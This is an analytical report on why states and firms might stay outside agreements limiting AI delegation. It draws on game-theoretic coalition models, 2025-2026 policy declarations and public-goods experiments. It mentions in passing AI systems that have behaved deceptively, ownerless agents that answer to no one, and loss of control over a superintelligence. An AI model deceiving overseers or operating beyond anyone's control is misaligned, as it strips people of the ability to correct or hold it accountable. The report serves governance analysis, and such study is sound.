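# Holdouts and Outsiders to Agreements That Limit AI Delegation

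## What an agreement to limit AI delegation would cover, and who stands outside it

An agreement to limit AI delegation would commit a group of states, or a group of firms, to keep people in charge of certain decisions and work that an AI system could do alone. Delegation means handing decisions or work to an AI system that acts without a human approving each step. Full delegation removes the human altogether. No binding agreement of general scope appears to exist, but through the autumn of 2026 heads of government, company executives and scientists publicly called for AI to stay under human control. If an agreement grew out of those calls, some of the actors whose conduct matters would stay out of it, as often happens in international politics. A holdout is a state, firm or group that could join but does not. Other outsiders, such as the many private users of AI, could not join even if they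 wanted to, because no one can sign for all of them.

### Delegation in a firm, a ministry and an army

Suppose a supermarket chain uses an AI system to forecast sales. If the system proposes an order each evening and a buyer checks it and sends it, the chain has delegated very little. If the system sends the orders itself, bargains with suppliers and drops those that deliver late, while the buyer only reads a weekly summary, the chain has delegated purchasing. The delegation is full once the chain dismisses the buyer and nobody reads the summary.

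A ministry that pays disability benefits could go through the same stages. Its system would first draft decisions for caseworkers, then decide simple claims itself, and finally decide all claims and appeals. In an army, an air-defence battery's software might recommend a target to an officer who gives the order to fire. Under delegation, the software fires according to rules a commander set hours earlier. Under full delegation, nobody at the battery could stop it.

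By delegating decisions, the supermarket saves wages and reacts faster than its rivals, the army gains seconds, and the ministry, which has no competitor for its claimants, mostly saves money. In all three cases, an outsider can hardly tell a delegated decision from one that a person made. A supplier who receives an order does not know whether a buyer looked at it. Having a human involved is also not worth much by itself, because an official who approves four hundred decisions a day is probably not reading them. Anyone who drafts a limit on delegation therefore has the difficult task of defining what counts as approval.

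### Why restraint costs a lone actor so much

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition will push firms and governments to replace people with AI, even if they would prefer to keep people in charge. They also argue that this can end badly even when every AI system does what its owner tells it to do.

They argue that economies serve people because people earn by working and steer production by spending. For over a century, about 60% of US output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. If AI takes over the work, wages shrink, and people lose influence as buyers, strikers and savers. A government that lives on taxes on AI profits also has less reason to attend to citizens whose wages it no longer needs to tax. This loss of influence doesn't require any machine to rebel, because it comes from many separate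 decisions to delegate, each of them sensible for whoever makes it.

Kulveit and colleagues name four pressures behind those decisions in the economy:

- AI systems will eventually make faster and better choices about investment, supply and prices, so that a company which insists on strict human oversight falls behind.
- A human expert takes years to train, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power.
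- Employers of people must deal with minimum wages, safety rules and social contributions, and few equivalent costs fall on AI.
- Firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, and they do so before it has taken over anything.

The fourth matters for any agreement that comes late, because members would have to promise to use people whom nobody had trained.

In an invented example, two supermarket chains each earn 3 on every 100 of sales, and one of them saves 2 by delegating fully to AI. That chain can cut its prices by 2 and still earn 3. If the other chain abstains from delegation but matches the cut to keep its customers, it earns only 1. If it doesn't match the cut, its customers move to the delegating chain, where AI does the work the abstainer had hoped to reserve for people. Either way the abstainer earns less, and its restraint does rather little for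 the world. An agreement between the two chains to limit delegation removes the problem, but the problem returns if a third chain stays outside the agreement.

Kulveit and colleagues reason from incentives and do not measure how large the careful firm's disadvantage would be. They write that such a firm "would likely" suffer one. Where a wrong order costs more than a buyer's wage, or where customers and insurers insist on a person, the careful firm may keep its place. Governments could also reduce the third pressure by changing their tax and labour laws, without any treaty. The argument is weaker for states than for firms, since a market can ruin a supermarket in a few years but ministries do not go bankrupt. Armies are perhaps closer to firms, although war tests them only rarely.

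The paper also claims that firms that profit from replacing people will use their money to influence politics and public opinion, so that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. If that is right, members of an agreement would have to deal with their own companies as well as foreign ones.

### Limits on use and limits on training

Most proposals for international control of AI concern training, the process that produces a model, rather than its use. One example is the treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. A limit on delegation concerns use, and therefore inference, the running of a trained model.

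A cap on training does not restrict the use of existing models, so a ministry could hand all its benefit claims to last year's model without breaching it. Under a limit on delegation, laboratories could still build stronger models, and each stronger model would raise the reward for breaking the limit. A delegation limit must also reach far more people. Few organisations can train a leading model, because it takes a large data centre and a great deal of money, but anyone with access to a model can delegate to it. Proof that inspectors could find a secret training run would therefore be weak evidence that they could find a battery commander who has stopped looking at his screen and lets a model decide.

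### Who the outsiders are

The most obvious outsiders are rival states that could sign but stay out, either because they want an advantage or because they doubt that the others will keep their word. Firms are in a similar position when the agreement is among companies. When it is among states, national law binds the firms of every member. Havens are another kind of outsider. They are jurisdictions that attract an activity by restricting it less than others do. A haven may not want to delegate anything itself, but it wants the business of those who do, which makes it easier to buy off than a rival, at least in principle.

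Diffuse users, the many people and small businesses that let AI agents run parts of their affairs, have nobody who could negotiate for them. Some of them use open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Criminal groups already break laws that carry prison terms, so another prohibition is unlikely to deter them. Ownerless agents are AI systems that keep running although no person or company answers for them. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some systems may "effectively own themselves". Such an agent could not sign an agreement, and no government could fine it.

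The last type of outsider is a part of a member state that the agreement does not cover. A state may sign but exempt its army or intelligence services, and states have so far tended to deal with military AI in separate declarations. A list of signatories does not show these exemptions. But if the concern is that a state will let AI decide when to shoot, an exempt army is as much an outsider as the army of a state that never joined.

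### Four problems that outsiders cause

Competitive loss, the supermarket problem, occurs when members lose customers, investment or battles to those who delegate. The size of the loss depends on how much advantage full delegation gives and on whether members face the outsider in the same market or on the same battlefield. A holdout that trades with nobody puts little competitive pressure on members.

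Leakage is the movement of restricted activity to places or actors that the restriction does not reach. For example, a bank barred from letting AI decide on loans at home could buy the decisions from a company abroad. In a recent case, the US government extended its export controls to third countries because it thought the first version leaked. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in the data centres of third countries, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC but Face New AI Chip* (2026). Shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. The chips are used for both training and inference, so these rules restrict access to computing power and affect delegation only indirectly.

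Free riding is less visible. A free rider benefits from the members' restraint, for example through a lower risk of accidental war, without accepting any limits itself. It may not take customers from anyone, but it makes members less willing to keep to their limits, because each can see that staying outside is less burdensome.

Direct harm is damage that the outsider's AI does to members or to everyone. How much of it an agreement can prevent depends largely on whether the harm is cumulative or single-breach. Cumulative harm grows with the total amount of delegation, so a small holdout adds little. Single-breach harm is harm that one violator can cause to everyone, whatever the others do. An agreement that covers 95% of all delegation would prevent most cumulative harm, but it might do almost nothing to prevent single-breach harm if the dangerous actor is among the other 5%.

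Kulveit and colleagues describe a cumulative harm. On their account, a small state that delegates everything becomes dangerous to the rest of humanity if competition with it draws members of the agreement back into delegating. Its own delegation does not disempower people elsewhere. Someone who fears that a single AI system could attack power grids or help make a pathogen would worry about the same state for a different reason, and would want a different agreement.

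### What exists in late 2026

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of leading AI companies, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). The appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, warns that AI systems are gaining autonomy to act and decide even though some have already behaved deceptively. By late November 2026, governments had produced a set of declarations.

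The call with the widest support came from Finland and Norway on 21 September 2026. At launch, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) had 22 signatories: leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including two signatories from Finland, and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Singapore's prime minister signed, but Singapore is also on the American list of places from which chip access might leak, so a state can belong to one arrangement and still concern the makers of another.

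Only one sentence of the call deals directly with delegation: "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." The signatories do not define any of these words. Their three requests concern testing before release, common standards with shared reports of serious incidents, and a possible new institution that could set standards and enable verification. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The call is not binding and sets no thresholds. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* (2026), Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, objected that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on, and that the EU and the US could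 enforce the laws they already have. His point about time is fair, but enforcing European and American law would still leave out anyone those laws do not reach.

France followed on 9 November with the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Six states signed it (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), along with ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta among the non-signatories. Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting without signing, according to Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The companies that signed promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go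 wrong. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observed that the French presidency's communiqué contains no timetable or sanctions.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a self-policing accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (September 2026). Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) says the accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism. In a letter covered by the same article, about 400 scientists called such commitments insufficient and asked for an international body to set containment standards. Earlier that month, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". ANI's "Sam Altman,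 Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development..." (September 2026) lists his three proposed steps as outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Pacing of this kind would slow the arrival of stronger models but would not require any customer to keep a person in charge of anything.

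The United States and China, absent from both the September call and the Paris Call, have dealt with each other directly. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the two countries agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, whereas the word normally means a system that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive work. *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing models and for keeping human judgment in command, and had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents.

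Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him more fully, adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This is the closest thing to an agreed limit on delegation between the two leading AI powers, and it concerns use rather than training. But it rests on one official's account in an interview. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. The word "major"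 could also allow autonomy in lesser actions, and nobody has said which actions count as major. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke at the same summit against global rules that could constrain AI.

None of these texts and statements legally requires anyone to keep a person involved in a decision. Because no general limit on delegation is in force, nobody has yet been able to observe how a holdout behaves or how members respond. The evidence is therefore largely indirect. It comes from models and experiments, restrictions on chips and on access to AI services, and treaties on other subjects. How far it applies to the use of AI has to be argued case by case.

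## Formal models of partial agreements

A formal model can show which assumptions make an agreement fail when some actors stay outside it, but it cannot measure the size of real effects. The model that fits delegation best is in *The AI Layoff Trap*, by the economists Falk and Tsoukalas (2026). In it, firms replace workers with AI even though all of them would earn more if they all replaced fewer. The model covers the use of AI and takes the technology as given.

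### The automation game

Falk and Tsoukalas model a sector of N identical firms. Each has the same number of tasks and chooses what share of them to hand to AI. Automating a task saves the firm s, the difference between a worker's wage and the price of the AI. But the worker who did the task loses income and buys less, which costs the sector ℓ in sales. This loss depends on the wage, how much of it workers spend in the sector, and how much of their lost income they recover through new jobs or transfers. Competition divides the sector's sales evenly, so a firm that automates a task loses only ℓ/N in sales, and its rivals lose the rest. The parameter k represents friction, since each further task is harder to fit into an automated system than the one before.

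Leaving out a constant that is the same for every firm, profit per task is

s·a − ℓ·A − (k/2)·a²

where a is the share of tasks the firm itself automates and A is the average share across all firms. A firm acting alone does best at a = (s − ℓ/N)/k, whatever its rivals do. If all N firms decided together, they would choose (s − ℓ)/k, which is lower. A coalition of M firms that maximises its joint profit chooses (s − Mℓ/N)/k. Its members take account of the sales they cost each other and ignore the sales they cost outsiders, so they still automate too much, by ℓ(1 − M/N)/k.

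One example in the paper has seven firms, a wage of 1 and an AI price of 0.3, so s = 0.7. Workers spend half their wages in the sector and recover 30% of any lost income, so ℓ = 0.35. With k = 1, firms without an agreement each automate 65% of their tasks, while firms in a coalition of all seven would each automate 35%. Profit per task is 0.016 without an agreement and 0.061 in the full coalition, so the race hurts owners as well as workers. If one firm limits itself to 35% while the other six stay at 65%, it earns −0.029 per task, which is the same predicament the supermarket faces.

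Automation in this sense is similar to delegation but not identical. A firm could let AI do a task and still have a manager approve each result, but the model does not include that approval step.

### Why the agreement shrinks to three

Economists who study treaties have a standard test of stability for agreements that no higher authority enforces. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) defines an agreement as internally stable if no member can improve its payoff by leaving and externally stable if no outsider can improve its payoff by joining.

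An agreement that passes both parts of the test is self-enforcing. Economists first applied the test in 1983 to price-fixing cartels, where a firm outside the cartel gets the high price without cutting its own output.

The following calculation applies this test to Falk and Tsoukalas's profit equation. They do not run the test themselves.

Suppose an agreement has M members and one of them leaves. The leaver can now automate as much as suits it alone, which raises its profit by ½(M − 1)² units, where one unit is ℓ²/(N²k). But the remaining members now have one firm fewer to protect, so each of them automates slightly more. The sales that disappear as a result cost the leaver M − 1 units. Staying minus leaving therefore comes to

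(M − 1) − ½(M − 1)² = −(M − 1)(M − 3)/2 units.

This is positive for two members, zero for three and negative for every larger number. The gain from leaving grows with the square of the membership, while the cost of provoking the others grows only in proportion to it. In the seven-firm example one unit is 0.0025, which gives these profits per task:

| Members | Share of tasks each member automates | Profit of a member that stays | Profit of a member that leaves |
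|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 55% | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.028 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| 6 | 40% | 0.048 | 0.066 |
| 7 | 35% | 0.061 | 0.091 |

Starting from the bottom row of the table, firms would leave a full agreement until three members remained. A fourth firm would not join them, because it earns 0.031 outside and would earn 0.028 inside. The agreement would shrink to three members whatever the values of s, ℓ, k and N, as long as there are at least three firms and each automates some but not all of its tasks.

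When three of seven firms join, average automation falls from 65% to 61%, and the sector gains about 24% of the extra profit that a full agreement would bring, though four fifths of that gain goes to the firms outside. In a sector of a hundred firms, three members would secure roughly 0.1% of the possible gain. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, similarly found that a self-enforcing environmental treaty achieves little when many countries share the resource. He found this both in a model that determines the number of signatories, the terms and the outsiders' actions together, and in one where countries play a repeated game.

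The number three depends on firms being able to automate a little more or a little less. Without friction (k = 0), each firm automates everything or nothing, and a coalition gains from restraint only if the loss its members together bear exceeds the saving (Mℓ/N > s). With seven firms, s = 0.3 and ℓ = 0.5, that takes five members. If one of the five leaves, the other four have no reason to hold back, so everyone automates and the leaver ends up with −0.20 instead of the −0.14 it gets by staying. A sixth firm would rather remain outside, where it earns 0.16. The agreement holds at five because any member's departure would end it. This, too, is a calculation from Falk and Tsoukalas's equations, but it fits with what Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found in an all-or-nothing game. He proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but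 that what counts as small varies so much that three countries can be too many for one problem and 200 few enough for another.

Both calculations make the common assumption that a firm obeys the agreement while it is a member. A text from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture organisation, describes the usual approach as treating signatories as if they colluded to maximise their joint benefit. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) uses a similar assumption but notes that a member who cannot leave an agreement can still fail to honour it. In the seven-firm example, a member that stays and secretly automates 65% of its tasks earns 0.106, more than the 0.091 it would get by leaving openly, because the others do not react. A secret cheat gains even in the three-member agreement. Falk and Tsoukalas think that rivals could not observe or verify a firm's automation rate, and outsiders would find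 it even harder to see whether a person really approved a decision. The estimate of three members may therefore be too optimistic for an agreement on delegation.

Other assumptions may make cooperation look harder than it is. The firms in the example are identical, whereas real states and firms differ in what they gain and lose from restraint. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), a study of space debris, draws on earlier research in which such differences made larger and more useful self-enforcing coalitions possible. Repetition might also help, since members can punish a defector in later rounds. But repeated games with patient players usually allow so many outcomes that they predict little, as *Does the grand coalition form?* points out. Falk and Tsoukalas add that a firm that has dismissed its staff and paid for new systems will not easily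 reverse this, so later punishment comes too late to undo the breach.

### Clauses, penalties and payments

A minimum participation clause can remove the gain from holding out. Suppose the agreement binds nobody until all seven firms have joined, and lapses if one leaves. A firm that stays out then gets 0.016 instead of 0.091, because there is no agreement to benefit from. Since it would get 0.061 by joining, every firm joins, and the agreement needs no penalty.

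The clause works only if the other six firms would abandon the agreement when the seventh refuses to join. But they would earn 0.048 by going ahead without it and 0.016 by giving up, so they have good reason to waive the clause, and a firm that foresees this will refuse. The clause also lets any one firm block the agreement, even for reasons outside the model. Drafters could remove this veto by lowering the threshold to five, but then exactly five firms would join, and the two outside would earn 0.066 each, compared with 0.036 for each member.

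A penalty works without any such threat of collapse. In the example, a firm gains 0.030 by leaving the full agreement, so charging any outside firm slightly more than that keeps all seven in. The charge is heavy, at two thirds of what each firm gains from having the agreement, and the fraction rises to 98% with a hundred firms. Someone also has to impose the charge, which some treaties have tried to do by restricting trade with outsiders.

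The members could instead pay the holdout to join. When the seventh firm joins, the other six together gain 0.083, which is more than the 0.030 it needs. But this works only as long as the others do not demand the same treatment. If all seven demanded the 0.091 that a lone outsider earns, they would need a total of 0.64, and the full agreement produces only 0.43.

Falk and Tsoukalas prefer a tax to any of these. A charge of ℓ(1 − 1/N) per automated task, or 0.30 in the example, makes each firm pay for the sales its rivals lose when it automates, and lowers automation to 35% without requiring anyone's consent. A government can also demand payroll and purchasing records that rivals cannot see. These powers solve the holdout problem within one country, but not between countries. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a tax in one country alone could cause leakage by pushing automation abroad.

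### How much rests on lost demand

In this game, firms want an agreement because automation reduces their number of customers, but economists dispute whether it would. The dispute intensified in February 2026, when Citrini Research published a scenario in which AI layoffs drag the American economy into crisis by 2028. The economist Brian Albrecht replied in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Economic Forces, 2026) that every dollar of output is income to somebody. If labour's share falls, he argued, owners receive the difference and spend or invest it. He added that prices also fall, so people can buy things they could not afford before. Fortune (2026) reported a similar objection from the trading firm Citadel Securities, which argued that the scenario requires labour income to collapse entirely and owners to spend none of their profits.

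These replies address Citrini's essay, and Falk and Tsoukalas assume much less than the essay does. Their sector loses sales whenever other spending in that sector does not fully replace what the displaced workers used to buy. They also allow for spending by owners. By their formula, if owners spent half of their profits in the sector, the seven firms would automate 61% of tasks instead of 65%, still far above 35%. But Albrecht's point does expose a weakness, because a model with a single sector leaves out money that moves to another sector and raises profits there. Falk and Tsoukalas expect that adding sectors would worsen the problem, since layoffs in each would reduce spending in all the others. They have not modelled this, and *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. In that paper's model, positive effects on demand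 offset most of the loss to exposed workers, although concentrated share ownership limits how much of the profit from AI is spent on consumption.

Much also depends on how quickly displaced workers find new work. If they recover all their income, ℓ is zero and the firms have no need for an agreement. If they move into better-paid jobs, ℓ is negative and firms automate too little. Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, citing evidence that workers in earlier waves of layoffs suffered large and lasting losses. They admit, however, that AI has not yet displaced enough people to test their model, which predicts that profits would fall during mass layoffs. The newsletter Unpopular Front quotes a reworded abstract of their paper that places the model in "a transitioning economy", so the harm may be temporary.

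The three-member result holds despite most of this. It applies for any positive ℓ and for any harm, not only lost sales, that grows in proportion to total delegation and falls equally on everyone. The loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe might be such a harm, though nobody has shown that it grows proportionally. The basic model also leaves out the price war between the supermarkets, because a firm that automates more takes no customers from its rivals. When Falk and Tsoukalas add AI that produces more per task than a person does, firms automate further to win market share, but none gains any because they all do it.

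Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, also assume that automation reduces demand, but they reach a more hopeful conclusion about agreements. In their model of a local service economy, a firm that keeps its staff earns more from each additional customer, because people can tailor and check the work, but it has to pay them even when business is slow. Keeping staff is therefore worthwhile only when the market is large, which happens when most firms keep theirs. In an invented example, a firm needs a market of size 1.2 to make keeping staff worthwhile, and the market size is 1.04 if every firm automates and 1.4 if none does. Once about 44% of firms keep their staff, the rest want to do so too. An agreement that gets past this tipping point needs no penalties and can tolerate holdouts, because they now have a reason to keep their staff as well.

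Banerjee and Wang treat Falk and Tsoukalas's outcome as the special case in which this feedback is too weak to change anyone's decision. In their illustration, the outcome depends on how much the AI can do unattended. For uses with low or medium autonomy, keeping people is the only stable outcome. High autonomy creates the tipping point, and with still more autonomy, firms automate regardless of what others do. If that is right, an agreement on delegation would work best during a limited period, which stronger models would eventually end. The illustration uses chosen parameters, though, and gives no estimate of when that would happen. Expectations can also undo an agreement in the range where there is a tipping point, since firms that expect others to automate later may automate now.

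### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Trust between firms doesn't help in the automation game, because each firm prefers to automate whatever the others do. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list five conditions that help AI companies cooperate on safety: trust, large shared gains from cooperation, large shared losses if everybody defects, little to lose for a company that cooperates alone, and little to gain for one that defects. They write about AI development, where the shared losses could be very large.

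Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a model around such a loss. Two states, a leader and a laggard, each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The model concerns development and not use, so it bears on delegation mainly by showing how a different kind of harm changes the incentives. It has four variables:

- The capability gap measures how far the leader is ahead.
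- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and the loser gets 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. It can exceed 1, which means that the disaster is worse than winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, makes the result of the race less predictable.

A state that races improves its chance of winning but accepts a 15% risk of losing control if it wins, a risk it would avoid by pausing. The 15% figure is based on surveys of AI researchers.

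Four situations are possible, depending on the values. Both states race if they fear the rival's victory more than the disaster. Both pause if they fear the disaster enough. In the intermediate situation, trust, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. In the fourth, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

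The formulas in their appendix show how subversion comes about. If W = 1, so that the winner takes everything, σ = 0.1 and the gap is 0.2, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning when both states pause. Racing against a paused leader raises this to 38%, but in 15% of those wins the laggard loses control and its payoff is −C. Racing is therefore worth 0.38 × (0.85 − 0.15C) and pausing is worth 0.12, so the laggard races if C is below about 3.56.

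The leader has more to lose from a disaster and less to gain from speed. When the laggard is racing, the leader also races if C is below about 1.35 and otherwise pauses, which lowers its chance of winning from 88% to 62%. So if both states put the cost of disaster at twice the value of winning, the leader pauses in its own interest, without a treaty, even though the laggard races. The risk of losing control is then just under 6% (the laggard's 38% chance of winning multiplied by the 15% risk from racing), compared with 15% if both race and zero if both pause.

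The leader could bring the laggard in by reducing what the winner gains. If W is 0.7, because the winner shares some of the benefits or has less power to subdue the loser, the laggard's threshold drops from 3.56 to 2.19. More uncertainty also lowers the threshold, to 1.57 when σ is 0.2 and W is back at 1. For two equally capable states, at the original values, the formulas give a wide zone of trust, from C = 1.59 to C = 8.86, in which a pause holds only if each side believes it will hold.

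It is doubtful that the model describes real governments. C depends on perception, but the model gives both states the same value. A laggard that thought the danger exaggerated would race even if the leader were terrified, and Roussel and colleagues leave such differences in belief to later work. They argue that concern about AI is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded from 2023 onwards, but none of this evidence gives a value for C. Their "pause" is also an odd moratorium, since one state still wins when both pause, only safely and without extra speed. A ban under which nobody builds the system would have different payoffs. Roussel and colleagues also expect a stable pause to be less likely with more than two players. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute,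 which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### How many holdouts an agreement can bear

In the automation game the harm is cumulative, so each additional holdout reduces the agreement's benefit further. If six of the seven firms kept to 35% and the seventh automated 65% of its tasks, the agreement would prevent six sevenths of the avoidable loss of sales. When the six relax to 40%, as the model predicts, it prevents 71%. A group of states worried about lost wages or the slow decline of human influence could therefore accept a fair number of outsiders, as long as competition with them did not lead the members to resume delegating.

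When a single breach can cause a disaster, the risk does not fall in proportion to the number of actors that join an agreement. If a hundred actors could each build or run a dangerous system, and each had an independent 15% chance of causing a disaster, then disaster would be practically certain without an agreement. If 90 of them joined and complied, the risk would still be about 80%. With only one holdout it would be 15%, so most of the protection comes from the last ten to join. If the chance per actor were 1%, ten holdouts would leave a risk of about 10%. The risk therefore also depends on how likely each holdout is to cause a disaster, which nobody knows.

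When harm is cumulative, each actor has only a small reason of its own to hold back, which is why the seven-firm agreement unravels even though it could survive a few departures. But a state has a strong reason to hold back, even without an agreement, if it believes it could cause a disaster that would strike it along with everyone else. The actors that stay outside an agreement to prevent such a disaster are therefore likely to be those that doubt the danger or do not care about it, and neither a participation clause nor a share of the winnings is certain to persuade them to join.

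## Laboratory experiments on cooperation when some stay outside

The formal models assume that states and firms work out their own payoffs and act on them. Economists can test that assumption on people by paying them to play similar games in a laboratory. Typically, each player gets some money and decides how much to put into a common pool that benefits the others too. Contributing stands for restraint, and keeping the money stands for delegating freely. None of the games below involves AI, so they apply only by analogy to limits on its use or training.

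### Agreements rejected because one player stayed out

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl's *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009) studied whether people would bind themselves to an agreement when others could stay out. At the University of Amsterdam, 88 people played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, and another 76 played without the option of an agreement. Each player had 20 points per round, and every point contributed returned 0.4 points to each of the four group members. A contributor therefore lost 0.6 points for each point contributed, while the other three gained 1.2 points in total.

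Before contributing, the players chose whether to join an agreement to contribute everything. Those who chose to join learned how many others had done so, then voted on whether to put the agreement into force, which required a unanimous yes. Members split a running cost of 2 points and had to contribute everything, as agreed. Outsiders could contribute any amount.

Everyone earns 20 points if nobody contributes and 31.5 if all four join. If three join and the outsider contributes nothing, each member earns 23.3 and the outsider earns 44. Selfish players should therefore settle on three members, because those three earn more than they would with no agreement and the fourth earns more by staying outside. Five firms stayed together for the same reason in the automation game without friction. In a second version of the experiment, each point contributed gave every player 0.65 points, which lowers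 the predicted membership to two.

The players mostly refused partial agreements:

| Payment to each player per point | Players willing to join | Number of votes | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 34 | 97% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 65 | 77% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 114 | 31% |
| 0.65 | 2 | 40 | 63% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 59 | 63% |
| 0.65 | 4 | 99 | 9% |

In the first version, 83% of the agreements that came into force included all four players, compared with 68% in the second. Agreements too small to benefit their members were rare, as the theory predicts, but membership did not shrink to the smallest size that would benefit members.

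Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to fairness, since members' contributions would have benefited someone who gave nothing. Their figures also allow a more self-interested explanation. When no agreement came into force in the first version, players still contributed 4.2 points on average, which left them with about 22.5 points each, so a member lost less than one point by turning down a three-member agreement. In the second version the loss was nearly 5 points, yet groups still turned down most three-member agreements. One no vote was enough to reject an agreement, so if people voted independently, a 77% rejection rate would mean that about six in ten individual votes were in favour. And because the same four people met for 20 rounds, some may have voted no to make the fourth join next time.

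Whatever the motive, the refusals matter for minimum participation clauses. In theory, such a clause is weak because the willing members would rather waive it than lose the agreement. These players often let the agreement lapse instead, and the share of agreements in force that included everyone rose from 70% in the first five rounds to 86% in the last five (48% to 60% in the second version). But if members of a delegation agreement insisted on equal treatment in the same way, one holdout who would never join could leave them with no agreement. Kosfeld and colleagues recall that when the United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he did not think it would succeed without the Americans.

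The option of an agreement still raised average contributions, from 5.0 to 10.6 points in the first version and from 12.4 to 14.1 in the second, though the second increase could be due to chance. But when people in the second version had the option and didn't reach an agreement, they contributed only 8.5 points, compared with 12.4 among people who never had the option. That gap is only marginally significant, but if it is real, a failed negotiation can itself reduce contributions.

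Another test of coalition theory gave more support to the pessimists. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that groups often came close to the best joint outcome when the rules forced every player to take part in negotiating a lowest common denominator, but nobody can force sovereign states to do this.

### Moving to the group with punishment

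Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let people choose between a group with punishment and a group without it. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, by Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, reports a replication run in seven European laboratories between 2019 and 2021. The original experiment had 84 participants and the replication had 1,008. In both, participants played 30 rounds in sets of 12.

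At the start of each round, every participant picked a group, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally within that group. Everyone then got another 20 tokens. In the group with sanctions, a player could spend one of these tokens to take three tokens away from another member or give another member one.

In the original experiment, 37% of participants chose the group with sanctions in the first round. Its members earned 39 tokens that round, while those in the other group earned 44, but after about five rounds the group with sanctions was earning more. By round 30, 93% were in that group, where they contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4 out of a possible 52. The few who remained outside contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9. Gürerk and colleagues slightly overstate this result in their abstract,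 quoted by Giberson (2006), when they write that the "entire population" migrated.

In five of the seven laboratories, the replication met all the criteria that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance. In Oxford only 64% of participants ended up in the group with sanctions, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more than the other participants. In Valencia the group with sanctions took about ten rounds to pull ahead.

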